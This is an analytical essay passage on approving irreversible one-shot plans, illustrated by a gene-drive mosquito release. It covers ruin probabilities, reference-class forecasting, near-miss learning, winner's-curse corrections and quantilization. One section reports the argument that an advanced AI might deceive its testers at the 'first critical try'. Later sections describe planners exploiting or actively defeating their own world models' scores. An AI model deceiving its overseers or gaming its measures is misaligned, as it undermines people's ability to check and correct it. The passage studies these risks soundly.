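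Bostrom's earliest man-made example is the first atomic test. Some people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. If the fear had been justified, nobody would have survived to learn of the error, so the physicists had to rely on calculation.

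A decision-maker in this position also has a misleading record. A company that looks only at its own history will always find that it has survived, whether its risks were small or it was lucky, while an outsider who follows a hundred companies can count the ones that go bankrupt.

### Why the correction has to come first

The case for treating such plans differently has two premises and a conclusion:

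1. A post-audit corrects errors through later decisions.
2. Some plans leave no later decision, or put the whole loss in the first error.
3. For those plans, any correction has to come before execution.

Post-audits can improve later decisions, but the prospect of an audit also makes forecasters more careful, so the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. The ministry can still get this second benefit by announcing an audit before the release, unless failure would leave nobody to carry it out.

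The second premise covers two situations. If a plan ends the decision-maker, there is no later decision. After a bad gene drive release, the ministry would still have many decisions to make, but it would have learned its first lesson only after the full harm was done.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) model the second situation mathematically. On each of T occasions, an agent can abstain and receive 0, or commit and receive at most 1, with no limit on how much it can lose. The agent knows that committing pays off in one familiar situation. It also knows that similar situations have similar payoffs, differing by at most L per unit of distance. But every situation it will face is at distance T from the familiar one.

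Suppose L is 1 and T is 100. As far as the agent knows, committing could earn 1 every time or lose 99 every time, and abstaining doesn't reveal which. If the agent never commits, it may give up a total of 100, and if it commits once to find out, it may lose 99. Liaw and Plaut prove that in this setting no method can guarantee that the agent's average shortfall from the best choices shrinks toward zero as T grows.

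They conclude that the agent should always abstain, but that depends on giving priority to the worst case. If both possibilities in the example are equally likely, trying once and continuing only if it goes well has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 99, or 0.5, which is slightly better than abstaining. In the proof, the situations also become more unfamiliar as the number of occasions grows, so one failed trial can cancel the gains from all the others. The theorem shows that the agent can't run a trial without risking a large loss, but it doesn't show that refusing is always right.

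The argument has the same limit. The ministry can use it to decide when to look for errors, but not whether to approve the release. Leaving malaria in place also has irreversible effects, because people die of it.

### The arithmetic of ruin

Suppose each decision carries a chance p of a terminal loss, independent of the others. The chance of getting through one decision is 1 − p, so the chance of surviving n of them is

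(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of terminal loss per decision | Survival after 10 decisions | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |

For small p, survival drops to one half after about 0.69/p decisions, or 69 decisions at a risk of 1% each.

A good average return does not protect against this. For example, a company might reinvest all its capital in one project after another, each with a 99% chance of increasing that capital by 20% and a 1% chance of wiping it out. On average, its capital grows by 18.8% per project. After 100 projects, its expected capital is about 30 million times the starting amount, but there is a 63% chance that it has nothing. The average comes entirely from the 37% of cases in which the company survives.

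The decisions don't have to be independent or equally risky. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and multiplies the chances of avoiding one in each round. Each chance is conditional on having avoided catastrophe so far, so the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, even when the risks are related.

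Plaut and colleagues also point out that most theories of learning by trial and error assume every mistake is recoverable. These theories usually aim for an average loss per round that shrinks toward zero, whereas Plaut and colleagues want the total chance of catastrophe to shrink toward zero, which is much harder.

Suppose a learner has a 1/2 chance of a terminal loss on its first decision, 1/3 on its second, 1/4 on its third and so on. It is clearly getting safer. Its chance of surviving n decisions is

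1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

A reviewer who looked only at the average risk per decision would see steady improvement, even as the learner's chance of having survived fell. After 99 decisions, the average risk is 4.2% and the chance of having survived is 1%. After 999, the average risk is 0.65% and the chance of having survived is 0.1%.

Compounding an average risk over many decisions can overstate the danger when all the decisions depend on one unknown fact. If p is 1%, the chance of surviving 100 decisions is 37%. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the average risk is still 1%, but the chance of survival is 57%, because there is a 50% chance that there is no danger.

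For a single decision, the formula gives only 1 − p, and the approver still has to find p.

### Planners tend to think their project is unique

An approver should be suspicious of any claim that a plan has no precedent. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) report psychological research showing that people strongly tend to treat problems as unique and to ignore past statistics when evaluating current plans. They distinguish the inside view, in which people base a forecast on the plan itself and on scenarios of how it will unfold, from the outside view, in which people ask how similar projects turned out.

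Kahneman had made this mistake himself. In 1976 he was working with a team on a curriculum about judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox estimated that 40% had failed and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years to finish.

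Kahneman concedes in McKinsey Quarterly that Fox's informal survey was hardly scientific. He also explains that the inside view is too optimistic, even when each step of a plan looks sound, because a big project can fail in a great many ways, most of them too unlikely for anyone to anticipate. The formula for ruin applies here too. If a plan can fail in 50 independent ways, each with a 2% chance, it avoids all of them only 36% of the time.

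One-shot plans need special treatment even if planners nearly always believe their project is unique and are nearly always wrong. Statistics from comparable projects improve the forecast, but they don't make the plan reversible. Kahneman's team could have quit at any time and lost a year or two of work. Learning that 40% of comparable mosquito releases had failed would give a ministry a much better forecast, but the ministry still couldn't recall the mosquitoes after releasing them.

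The approver can use Kahneman and Lovallo's finding without giving up the distinction. A planner shouldn't be able to avoid a downward adjustment to its forecast just by calling its plan unprecedented. If it reports no comparable cases, the approver can ask for the closest ones and why each was excluded. Choosing those cases and deciding how far to move the forecast toward them is a separate problem.

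### Learning from one case, or from near-misses

Sometimes a plan has only one or two comparable cases, far fewer than the roughly 25 that a firm needs to detect a 20% shortfall. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) describe how organisations learn from so little experience, by experiencing a rare event more richly and by simulating experience they haven't had.

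The Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) applies their ideas to aviation. It recommends treating an accident as a detailed story instead of a single data point. Investigators can compare how people with different expertise interpret the accident and examine the many small events that led to it. NASA's reviewers learned much more from the loss of the Mars Polar Lander this way than they would have by only counting it as a failure in a success rate.

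The Foundation also suggests treating each event as one draw from a range of events that could have happened. A near-miss between two aircraft causes no harm, but it can show how a collision could happen. Near-misses are the closest thing to a post-audit of a disaster that hasn't happened, and an organisation can collect them while it can still make a different decision.

But people can take the same near-miss as proof that the system works or as a sign that it is vulnerable, as Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) points out. One of its examples is an accident on a runway that was relatively short for a Boeing 737. Earlier landings using the same approach had looked like successes, but investigators concluded that a longer runway would probably have prevented the accident.

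*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* found the same problem in airline data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from their own accidents and those of other airlines, but they learned from near-misses only when the danger was obvious. The lessons of a near-miss are therefore easiest to overlook when it looks like an ordinary success.

Near-miss counts can also mislead if we don't know how often the hazard arises. In one of the Flight Safety Foundation's examples, 70% of the incidents in one air traffic sector happen while aircraft are climbing or descending, compared with 50% in another. Climbs and descents are the bigger problem in the second sector, because aircraft there spend only 10% of their flight time climbing or descending, compared with 70% in the first. In the second sector, an hour of climbing or descending is nine times as likely to produce an incident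 as an hour of level flight. The ministry would need similar figures to interpret escapes from its mosquito cages, including how many cages there were and how long they ran without an escape.

March and colleagues judge these strategies by whether the members of an organisation come to agree on what happened and whether they are right. They don't claim that the methods guarantee either. Everyone can accept a detailed story that identifies the wrong cause, and with only one case they can't test it on another. Stories and near-misses are good for finding particular faults, but much worse for estimating how likely a disaster is.

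### Many one-shot decisions as a portfolio

A society makes many decisions that it can't repeat, such as building a dam, approving a drug or changing its constitution. The errors in these decisions might cancel out even if each decision is unique. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that people are often too cautious because they consider the current choice on its own and forget how much risks even out when combined.

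The effect can be large. If a hundred independent projects each have an average gain of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, and the results are normally distributed, any one project has a 37% chance of losing money. Together they have an average gain of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 300, so the chance of an overall loss is less than 0.1%. A government that rejected each project because it might fail would give up an almost certain overall gain.

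This is a strong argument for accepting ordinary irreversible losses, including some large ones. It gets weaker if the projects share errors, which is likely if one planner proposed all of them using the same world model. With a correlation of 0.25 between any two projects, the chance of an overall loss rises from less than 0.1% to about 26%.

Relying on later gains to offset losses fails completely if one loss can end the portfolio, because those gains never arrive. Terminal risk therefore needs a stricter limit when plans are considered as a portfolio. Someone approving a single very valuable plan might tolerate a 1% chance of ending everything, but if a hundred approvers each accept an independent risk of that size, the chance that everyone survives is 37%.

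Adding up gains and losses also assumes that they fall on the same people. If the mosquito release destroys a fishery, a successful dam elsewhere in the country doesn't compensate the families who depended on the fishery. In Bostrom's terms, a national portfolio can look safe while it contains a terminal risk for one community.

### Does advanced AI allow only one critical try?

Most plans that involve AI are not one-shot. For example, a delivery company whose AI planner proposes new routes can try them in one city for a week and go back to the old routes if the new ones don't work. Even a very ambitious plan usually has stages, and people can correct it between stages. So an approver might expect to see very few true one-shot plans.

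Some writers think advanced AI will be such a case. Bostrom argued in 2002 that people can't handle existential risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience. One of his examples was a superintelligence whose makers mistakenly give it the wrong goals. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that developers can make mistakes with weak systems and try again. But he argues that they have to get alignment (making a system do what they intend) right on the "first critical try", when a system first becomes capable of killing everyone. He also expects many methods that work on weaker systems to fail at that point, partly because a more capable system may be able to deceive the people testing it.

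Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but expects them to learn a great deal from experiments and failures before it.

The sociologist Steve Fuller rejects more of the argument. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argues that humans lack the power to build a weapon that could annihilate humanity, and that they can recover from the errors science and technology normally produce. In another IEET essay, he criticises Bostrom for concentrating on preventing the worst outcomes instead of considering what new possibilities a risk might open up.

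Fuller is right that people have recovered from many disasters, and Bostrom agrees that societies learned to manage hazards such as epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error. But this record is weak evidence about disasters that would leave no survivors, because every surviving society has recovered from whatever happened to it.

Christiano's objection is harder to answer, and one of Bostrom's own examples supports it. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mouse pests accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed all the infected mice, and even half of the vaccinated ones. The virus doesn't affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. They learned about a possible catastrophe from a contained mistake, before anyone caused it.

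Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about how much the earlier failures have in common with the later ones. Plaut and colleagues have to make an assumption about this. In their model, an agent can ask a mentor what to do and reuse the advice in a similar situation. They assume that reusing it raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.01, advice from a situation 3 units away adds at most 3 percentage points to the risk. At 80 units, it could add up to 80 points, which makes the guarantee practically useless.

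Nobody knows how to measure that distance between today's AI systems and one that could kill everyone, so the model can't settle the dispute. For a plan with many stages, it does suggest that the approver should find the largest step that nobody can undo and ask the four questions about it, because a plan with nine reversible stages and one irreversible stage is still one-shot at the irreversible stage. The earlier stages help if people can survive a failure in any of them, such a failure would look like a failure in the final step, and someone has the authority to stop the plan.

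Staged tests of a gene drive can meet all of these conditions for faults that show up in a cage, but not for effects that appear only after the drive has spread across a region. The full release is still the first try for those effects.

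## Applying the record of other decisions to a plan that cannot be repeated

The ministry can't learn from its own release in time, but it can compare many other forecasts with their results and borrow a correction from them. This takes four steps:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Choose the form of the correction, such as a haircut or shrinkage.
3. Check that the conditions behind the past errors also hold for the new forecast.
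4. Widen the range around the corrected forecast where they may not hold.

A firm with two hundred audited projects can almost skip the check, because the same analysts will forecast its next project in the same way. For a one-shot plan, the check is most of the work. A correction carries over safely only if the old forecasts and the new one share:

- a forecasting method, including the world model
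- a similar amount of search, unless the correction allows for the difference
- errors of similar size, with very large ones equally rare
- the same freedom to revise the plan along the way
- the same definition of the result.

The size of the correction depends on how the result is defined. The Norwegian fields averaged 78% of forecast output by their second year, counting from the year production actually started. *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) puts the figure at about 60% when counting from the forecast start, which includes the effect of delays. If the ministry has promised to end malaria by a certain year, it needs the larger correction.

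### Choosing the reference class

The cases in a narrow reference class resemble the new plan more closely, but there are fewer of them, and narrowing the class makes it easier for the plan's supporters to leave out the failures.

Nesvold and Bratvold tested whether such features could predict how biased an oil field's forecast would be. They collected 16 facts about each of the 71 fields, including its size, water depth, reservoir quality, number of appraisal wells and the oil price before approval. None of the several machine learning models they tried had any predictive power. The data therefore would not have supported an operator who asked for a smaller correction because its reservoir was simple or well explored.

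This is a good reason to start with the broad class and to ask for evidence before narrowing it, but it doesn't prove that all fields are alike. With 71 fields, a feature needs a correlation of about 0.33 with the size of the miss to have an 80% chance of being detected, so the study could easily have missed one that explained 5% of the variation. The ministry has to start with the broad class anyway, because its closest cases are species that people introduced to control pests.

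### Three sources of records

| Source | What the ministry could compare with forecasts | What may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Similar projects by others | How far introduced species spread, and what they did to pests and to other wildlife | Different forecasters, methods and amounts of search |
| The same planner's low-stakes plans | Results of its spraying schedules or bed-net deliveries | Familiar conditions, short horizons and the chance to revise |
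| Partial outcomes of this plan | Mating rates, survival in cages, milestone dates, escapes | Effects that appear only after a full release |

Of these sources, only other people's projects include full-scale disasters. They provide little evidence of how far this planner overestimates, because somebody else made the forecasts, if anyone did. The planner's low-stakes plans can show the size of its errors, but a late delivery of bed nets provides no evidence of what happens when an introduced species goes wrong.

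The ministry can therefore use the two records to estimate different parts of the shrinkage formula. The results of other people's releases, even without forecasts, give the prior mean and prior variance, which are the average value of such plans and how much that value varies. Comparing the planner's own past forecasts with the results gives the error variance.

Partial outcomes have the advantage of being about the plan itself. Suppose the forecast rests on three independent assumptions that contribute equally to the variance of its error, and the ministry measures two of them exactly in cages. That removes two thirds of the variance, but the standard deviation falls by only 42%. The remaining assumption is likely to be the one that can't be tested in cages, such as how the strain behaves across a whole region.

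Sub-forecasts can also reveal a general tendency to optimism. If each of ten independent sub-forecasts were as likely to be too favourable as too unfavourable, at least nine would be too favourable only about 1% of the time. A ministry that found nine out of ten too favourable should suspect that its untested assumptions are too optimistic as well.

A planner can be much better at one kind of forecast than another. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) studied a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. The robot's world model predicted its distance from the nearest hazard. An accident followed within the planning horizon about once in 2,000 steps when the plan kept a safe distance in the model, and about once in 30 when it didn't. The same model greatly overestimated the robot's total reward, so a reviewer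 who checked only its safety forecasts would have trusted its reward forecasts too much.

### Haircuts and shrinkage under a stronger search

A planner may compare a hundred delivery schedules for bed nets but a million release schemes. A correction learned from the schedules must then still be accurate when applied to a search ten thousand times larger.

Suppose the true values of the candidates are normal with mean zero and variance one, and so are the errors. Each estimate is the sum of the two, with variance two and a standard deviation of √2. The expected highest estimate is then √2 times the figure for a standard normal distribution:

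- among 100 candidates, √2 × 2.51 = 3.55
- among 1,000,000 candidates, √2 × 4.86 = 6.88.

Since true values and errors vary equally, half of each estimate is real on average. The winning plans are worth 1.77 and 3.44.

A reviewer who audited only searches of 100 candidates would see an average disappointment of 1.77, and could not tell from that record whether to subtract 1.77 from the forecast or halve it. But for the best of a million candidates, subtracting 1.77 gives 5.11, which is 1.67 too high, while halving still gives the right answer, 3.44. A stronger search produces a higher forecast, and halving makes a larger correction to a higher forecast, whereas subtracting 1.77 corrects only for the disappointment expected from a search of 100.

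Multiplying by a fixed factor gives the same result as shrinkage here only because the average candidate is worth zero. If the average candidate were worth 10, a factor learned from the best of 100 would overestimate the value of the best of a million by about 1.2.

Companies that run many online experiments have the same problem, because they use the same data to pick the winning version of a product and to estimate its benefit. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a paper from Meta, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) note that the resulting bias grows with the noise and the selection threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. A uniform percentage cut therefore can't correct every estimate properly. They also warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, perhaps especially after selection, and they reduce this sensitivity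 by shrinking each experiment's estimate by a different amount. Meta can check such a method on new experiments, which the ministry doesn't have.

The best correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse from regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option, and shows that each calls for a different correction. The ministry mainly needs an accurate value for the one plan it is considering, so a correction designed to pick the best plan as often as possible could be the wrong correction to use.

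### When shrinkage fails too

Halving the forecast worked because the errors among the million candidates behaved exactly like those among the hundred. The next table keeps the search at a million candidates and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the example | Best forecast | Half of it | True value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Errors have Laplace tails, same variance | 10.4 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
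| Every forecast contains the same extra error of 3 | 9.9 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| The candidates are 10,000 variants of each of 100 designs | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| The error variance is 4 instead of 1 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 2.2 |

Fat-tailed errors are the most damaging. If true values are normal and errors are Laplace, a very high forecast almost always belongs to a plan worth about 1.4 whose error is huge. By Bayes' rule, the density of the true value m given a forecast V is proportional to exp(−m²/2) times the density of the error V − m, which is proportional to exp(−√2(V − m)) when the error is positive. As a function of m, this product is a normal curve centred on √2, whatever the value of V. Enlarging the search from a hundred candidates to a million therefore raises the best forecast from about 3.9 to 10.4 but adds almost nothing to the value of the chosen plan.

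If the errors have even fatter tails, a higher forecast can lead to a lower corrected estimate. For example, if the errors follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to variance one, a forecast of 10 should be corrected to about 0.4 and a forecast of 20 to about 0.2. This happens because errors that large, though rare, are much more common than true values that large.

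*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper about the models that score language models' answers during training, proves that the expected true value grows without limit as the required score rises, provided that true value has no upper limit and the tail of an independent error falls off faster than any exponential. Normal errors meet the condition on the tail, but Laplace errors don't. Because random sampling explores the extreme tail inefficiently, the paper also searches for inputs with unusually high scores. A hundred audits of ordinary plans have the same weakness as random sampling, since they show the typical size of an error but little about its tail.

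An error shared by every candidate plan doesn't affect which one wins, as *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out for robot planners. But the error does distort the comparison with bed nets. If every forecast is 3 too high, halving the winner's forecast removes only half of that error.

Errors shared by some candidates can make halving too lenient or too harsh. In the table, the 10,000 variants of each design have the same true value but separate errors, so the search has many more chances to find a lucky error than a good design. If the variants instead share one error and differ in true value, the best forecast is again about 6.5, but the plan is worth about 4.1. It is impossible to tell from the forecasts alone which case applies.

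A change in error variance is at least partly visible. If forecasts vary far more for release schemes than for delivery schedules, the world model may be less reliable about release schemes.

### How well corrections have carried over

Nesvold and Bratvold tested whether their correction factors work for later Norwegian fields. They fitted the factors to fields that started production between 1995 and 2013, about 70% of the total, and applied them to fields that started between 2014 and 2020. Average output was still well below the corrected forecast, and too many fields fell below the corrected low forecast. The forecast based on the production curves of abandoned fields, all of which started before the study period, was also too high.

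The later group contains only about 21 fields. If the ratio of outcome to forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5, as before, the group's average ratio is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. The year of approval was also one of the 16 facts that did not predict bias. So the test is better evidence that a correction can go out of date than that Norwegian forecasts got worse by any particular amount.

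Nesvold and Bratvold also fitted the factors to fields with up to 20 million cubic metres of expected reserves and tested them on larger fields, with up to 400 million. The factors worked well. The larger fields produced about 10% more than the corrected forecast after two and three years, but matched it after four and five. The corrected ranges were also about wide enough.

The correction carried over more easily to fields many times the size than to next year's fields, though a reviewer might have guessed the opposite. Size is the most obvious difference between a trial and a full-scale project, so the result is somewhat encouraging for the ministry. But oil fields don't reproduce, and the small and large fields had similar operators and forecasting methods.

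#### Planners that search learned world models

Younger's study of simulated robots makes a similar comparison for AI planners. Some planners drew thousands of random action sequences and refined them around the best ones. Another started from such a plan and improved it by following the model's gradients, the directions of change that raise the predicted return fastest. For each plan, Younger compared the predicted return with the return the robot received from the step where the plan began.

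| Planning horizon, in steps | Predicted minus received return, across planners |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 | 2.41 to 2.56 |

These errors were large, given that the combined planner earned an average of only 1.30 per episode on the easier task at the shortest horizon. But they were very stable, so a deduction of about 2 learned from any one planner would have worked for the others. Younger found no evidence that the combined planner exploited the model more than sampling did.

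Much of this optimism came from the network that estimates the return beyond the planner's horizon. Younger deliberately trained it to predict better-than-average results, because a planner should do better than whoever collected the data. The resulting error probably affects most candidates about equally, which would explain why different searches didn't make it much worse.

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with a simulated robot in a maze. They saved the robot's exact state, executed many alternative plans from it, and compared the predicted and actual distance from the goal for each plan. The model was too optimistic by 1.9 on average for action sequences recorded in the training data, but by 17.4 for plans from a long gradient search. A reviewer who based the discount on recorded actions would have missed nearly nine tenths of the error in the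 searched plans.

The search also stopped finding better plans long before the results it predicted stopped improving. The first 10 gradient steps cut the actual error from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 steps it was 23.4. The model's optimism nearly doubled during the search, from 8.6 to 16.7. The model also lost its ability to tell good plans from bad ones. It picked the best of eight recorded sequences 27% of the time, but when the eight sequences came from the search, it picked the best 12% of the time, about the 12.5% expected from guessing.

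The two studies tested different searches, so their results don't contradict each other. Younger's planner starts from a sampled plan, limits the size of each change and uses a world model built to be smooth. The search in Liu and colleagues' experiment starts from random plans and takes up to 90 steps. Neither study shows which of these differences matters. The planner's record is therefore useful to the ministry only if the planner made its low-stakes plans with the same search settings it used for the release plan.

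A stronger search can also improve real results. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a single plan for pushing a block to a target succeeded in 12.5% of episodes with a small search and 67.4% with a larger one, using the same scoring model. To tell when to expect this, Jia and colleagues score a plan that is known to work and check whether the model scores it higher than every plan the search found. If it does, the search missed a good plan, and more search may help. If it doesn't, the model's scores were wrong, and more search mostly raises the forecast.

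On the block-pushing task, 17 of one planner's 20 failures came from search. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the model never scored the working plan higher. The type of failure also changed with difficulty. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal, half of the planner's block-pushing failures came from errors in the model's scoring. More search may therefore help a planner on easy plans without helping it on a more ambitious one.

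#### Long plans without revision

Low-stakes plans tend to be short, and their owners can revise them. Younger's robot made a new plan at every step, so the return it received includes the benefit of correcting earlier mistakes. A mosquito release allows much less correction.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* measured the effect of planning only once instead of revising the plan along the way. With the larger search, planning once lowered one world model's success rate by 13.9 percentage points on two navigation tasks, but by only 0.7 points on block pushing. When the total amount of search was equal, planning once did better on block pushing, succeeding in 70 of 144 episodes, compared with 52 when the plan was revised. The loss from giving up revision depends heavily on the task, so the ministry can't assume a standard allowance for it.

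Long horizons cause a separate problem, because the model makes each prediction from its own previous prediction. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error in predicted return. Part of the bound grows with the square of the number of steps, even when errors don't amplify from one step to the next. Tripling the length of a plan could therefore increase that part ninefold. In Younger's experiment, tripling the horizon increased the optimism by less than a quarter. But his predictions always covered the robot's whole future, with the value network estimating the part beyond the horizon, and he trained a separate world model for each horizon. His results therefore don't cover the case where a planner with a record of ten-step plans proposes a thirty-step one.

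Some failures may not appear in the record of a weak search. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses four forms of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. The mildest form is much the same as the optimizer's curse and appears even under weak optimisation. The worst form, in which plans actively defeat the measure, is the hardest to observe beforehand, partly because only a powerful search can find such plans.

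Training a planner on its own world model can have a similar effect. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes such a planner, which can exploit the model's errors. Further finetuning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The planner also needs retraining for every new world model and goal horizon. Each retraining could change its errors, so the record of its earlier decisions may no longer apply.

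### Widening the range

If the ministry isn't sure that a correction carries over, it should widen its range as well as adjust the forecast. In the earlier example of 100 schemes, the best one's corrected value was 17.5 if the schemes really differed a lot (S = 12, E = 4) and 12.5 if the differences were mostly noise (S = 4, E = 12). In either case, the true value has a variance of S × E/(S + E), or 3, and a standard deviation of 1.7.

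Suppose the planner's record supports the first case, but the ministry thinks it equally likely that the world model is much noisier for mosquito releases, as in the second. The corrected value is then 15, halfway between the two. The variance is 9.25, the sum of the 3 that remains in each case and 6.25 (2.5²) for not knowing which case applies. The standard deviation therefore rises from 1.7 to 3.0, and reporting 15 with the narrower range would hide most of the uncertainty.

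The Norwegian data suggest that the width of forecast ranges needs its own correction. When Nesvold and Bratvold lowered the forecasts to remove the average optimism, the share of outcomes inside the ranges barely changed, because about as many outcomes moved out above the ranges as moved in from below. In the test on later fields, the corrected averages were still too high, but the corrected ranges were much less overconfident than the operators' own. The extra width made up for some of the error left in the averages.

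### Quantilization

The ministry could require the planner to propose plans that the existing record already covers, instead of applying that record to an unusual plan. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to do this, called quantilization. The planner starts with a base distribution, a way of generating plans that people have already audited, such as the plans that experienced public health teams tend to write. It ranks these plans by forecast value, keeps the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1) and picks one at random, in proportion to how often the base distribution produces it.

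*Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected every apple, but an extensive search using a flawed measure of quality might find the rotten one.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee. Let D(a) be the chance that the base produces plan a, Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer picks it, and c(a) its cost in harm that the forecast ignores, which is never negative. Keeping only the top fraction q makes each remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. So

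Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan a, and therefore

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

Picking a plan at random from the top fraction q of base plans, ranked by forecast, carries at most 1/q times the expected harm of picking from all of them. If one base plan in a million leads to disaster and q is 0.001, the chance of disaster is at most one in a thousand. It is that high only if every disastrous plan has a forecast in the top thousandth. The proof doesn't assume that the world model is accurate, so the limit holds however badly the model overrates the dangerous plans.

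Choosing the best of a million plans from the same base gives no such protection. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the million is disastrous, and if the world model overrates disastrous plans enough, the search will choose one whenever it finds one.

This protection lowers the chosen plan's forecast but does not always make the plan worse. In the example with normal errors, a plan from the top thousandth has an average forecast of 4.76 and an average true value of 2.38, while the plan with the highest forecast out of a million has an average true value of 3.44. With Laplace errors, both plans have an average true value of about 1.4, so the quantilizer's plan is almost as good.

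Choosing the best of a small sample also limits the risk. If a planner draws n plans from the base and takes the one with the highest forecast, the expected loss is at most n times that of a single draw, because the chosen plan's loss can't exceed the total loss of all n. Liu and colleagues' planner works roughly this way, with a generator trained on recorded actions proposing 100 plans and the world model picking one. The actual error was 20.2, lower than gradient search achieved at any length they tested. This result shows that staying close to past behaviour can work well, but it doesn't show that doing so was safe, because nobody had audited the generator's plans for rare disasters.

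Carey's own experiments were less encouraging. He compared quantilizers with full optimisers and with plain imitation of human players in three games, giving the learners a flawed measure of success in each. In one, a one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and the optimiser learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the optimisers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. A small q also leaves little data to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

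The guarantee depends on how accurately the base has been audited. If auditors believe that one plan in a million is disastrous but the real figure is one in ten thousand, the limit on the probability of disaster at q = 0.001 rises from one in a thousand to one in ten. Establishing even the higher base rate takes a very large number of cases.

The guarantee also covers only costs that can't be negative. Suppose half the base plans do hidden harm of 100 and the other half do hidden good of 100. Their hidden effects average to zero, but the quantilizer might select only from the harmful half, and each plan would then do harm of 100. The ministry therefore has to count the harms separately instead of auditing the average result. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

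Quantilization works best against harm concentrated in a few strange plans. If one ordinary-looking plan in 500 does serious harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could pick a harmful plan every time without breaking the limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, lists this problem among quantilization's weaknesses, along with poor results in repeated games.

Harm can also come from a combination of individually ordinary steps. If the planner quantilizes each step separately at q = 0.001, each step can make an action 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution, so two steps can make a particular pair of actions a million times as likely. The ministry would therefore need to audit whole plans. Past mosquito programmes may include enough whole plans for spraying or bed nets, but they include none for a self-spreading gene drive. A quantilizer built on those programmes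 would never propose releasing one, and adding such releases to the base distribution would introduce plans that nobody has audited.

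## Checking a plan against errors in the planner's world model

The ministry has no audited record of self-spreading gene drives, so it has to look for errors in the forecast itself. It can score the plan again with another model, lower the score where models disagree or have little data, or ask for a proof that the plan meets a safety requirement. All three are forms of pre-deployment validation, which means gathering evidence about a plan before carrying it out.

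### Scoring the plan with a second model

A planner tends to pick a plan that its world model overrates. A second model that wasn't used in the search is less likely to overrate that particular plan. The second model also needs its own data and assumptions. Bastani and colleagues showed with refugee matching that evaluating a plan on separate data doesn't help much if the new model makes the same mistakes.

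Suppose that N plans are equally good and that both models have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two models' errors on the same plan, and let r be the correlation between them across plans. Then

e₂ = r × e₁ + u,

where u averages zero and is independent of e₁. The planner picks the plan with the largest e₁. This choice has no effect on u, so the second score is too high, on average, by

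r × (expected maximum of N errors).

| Correlation between the models' errors | Excess in the second score, best of 100 plans | Best of 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.43 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 3.89 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 4.86 |

If the plans differ in true value, the winner's error is smaller, but the second score still removes the same fraction of it, 1 − r. The ministry shouldn't average the two raw scores, because that brings back part of the error that the second model removed. At a correlation of 0.5, the average overstates the best of a million plans by 3.65 standard deviations, compared with 2.43 for the second score alone.

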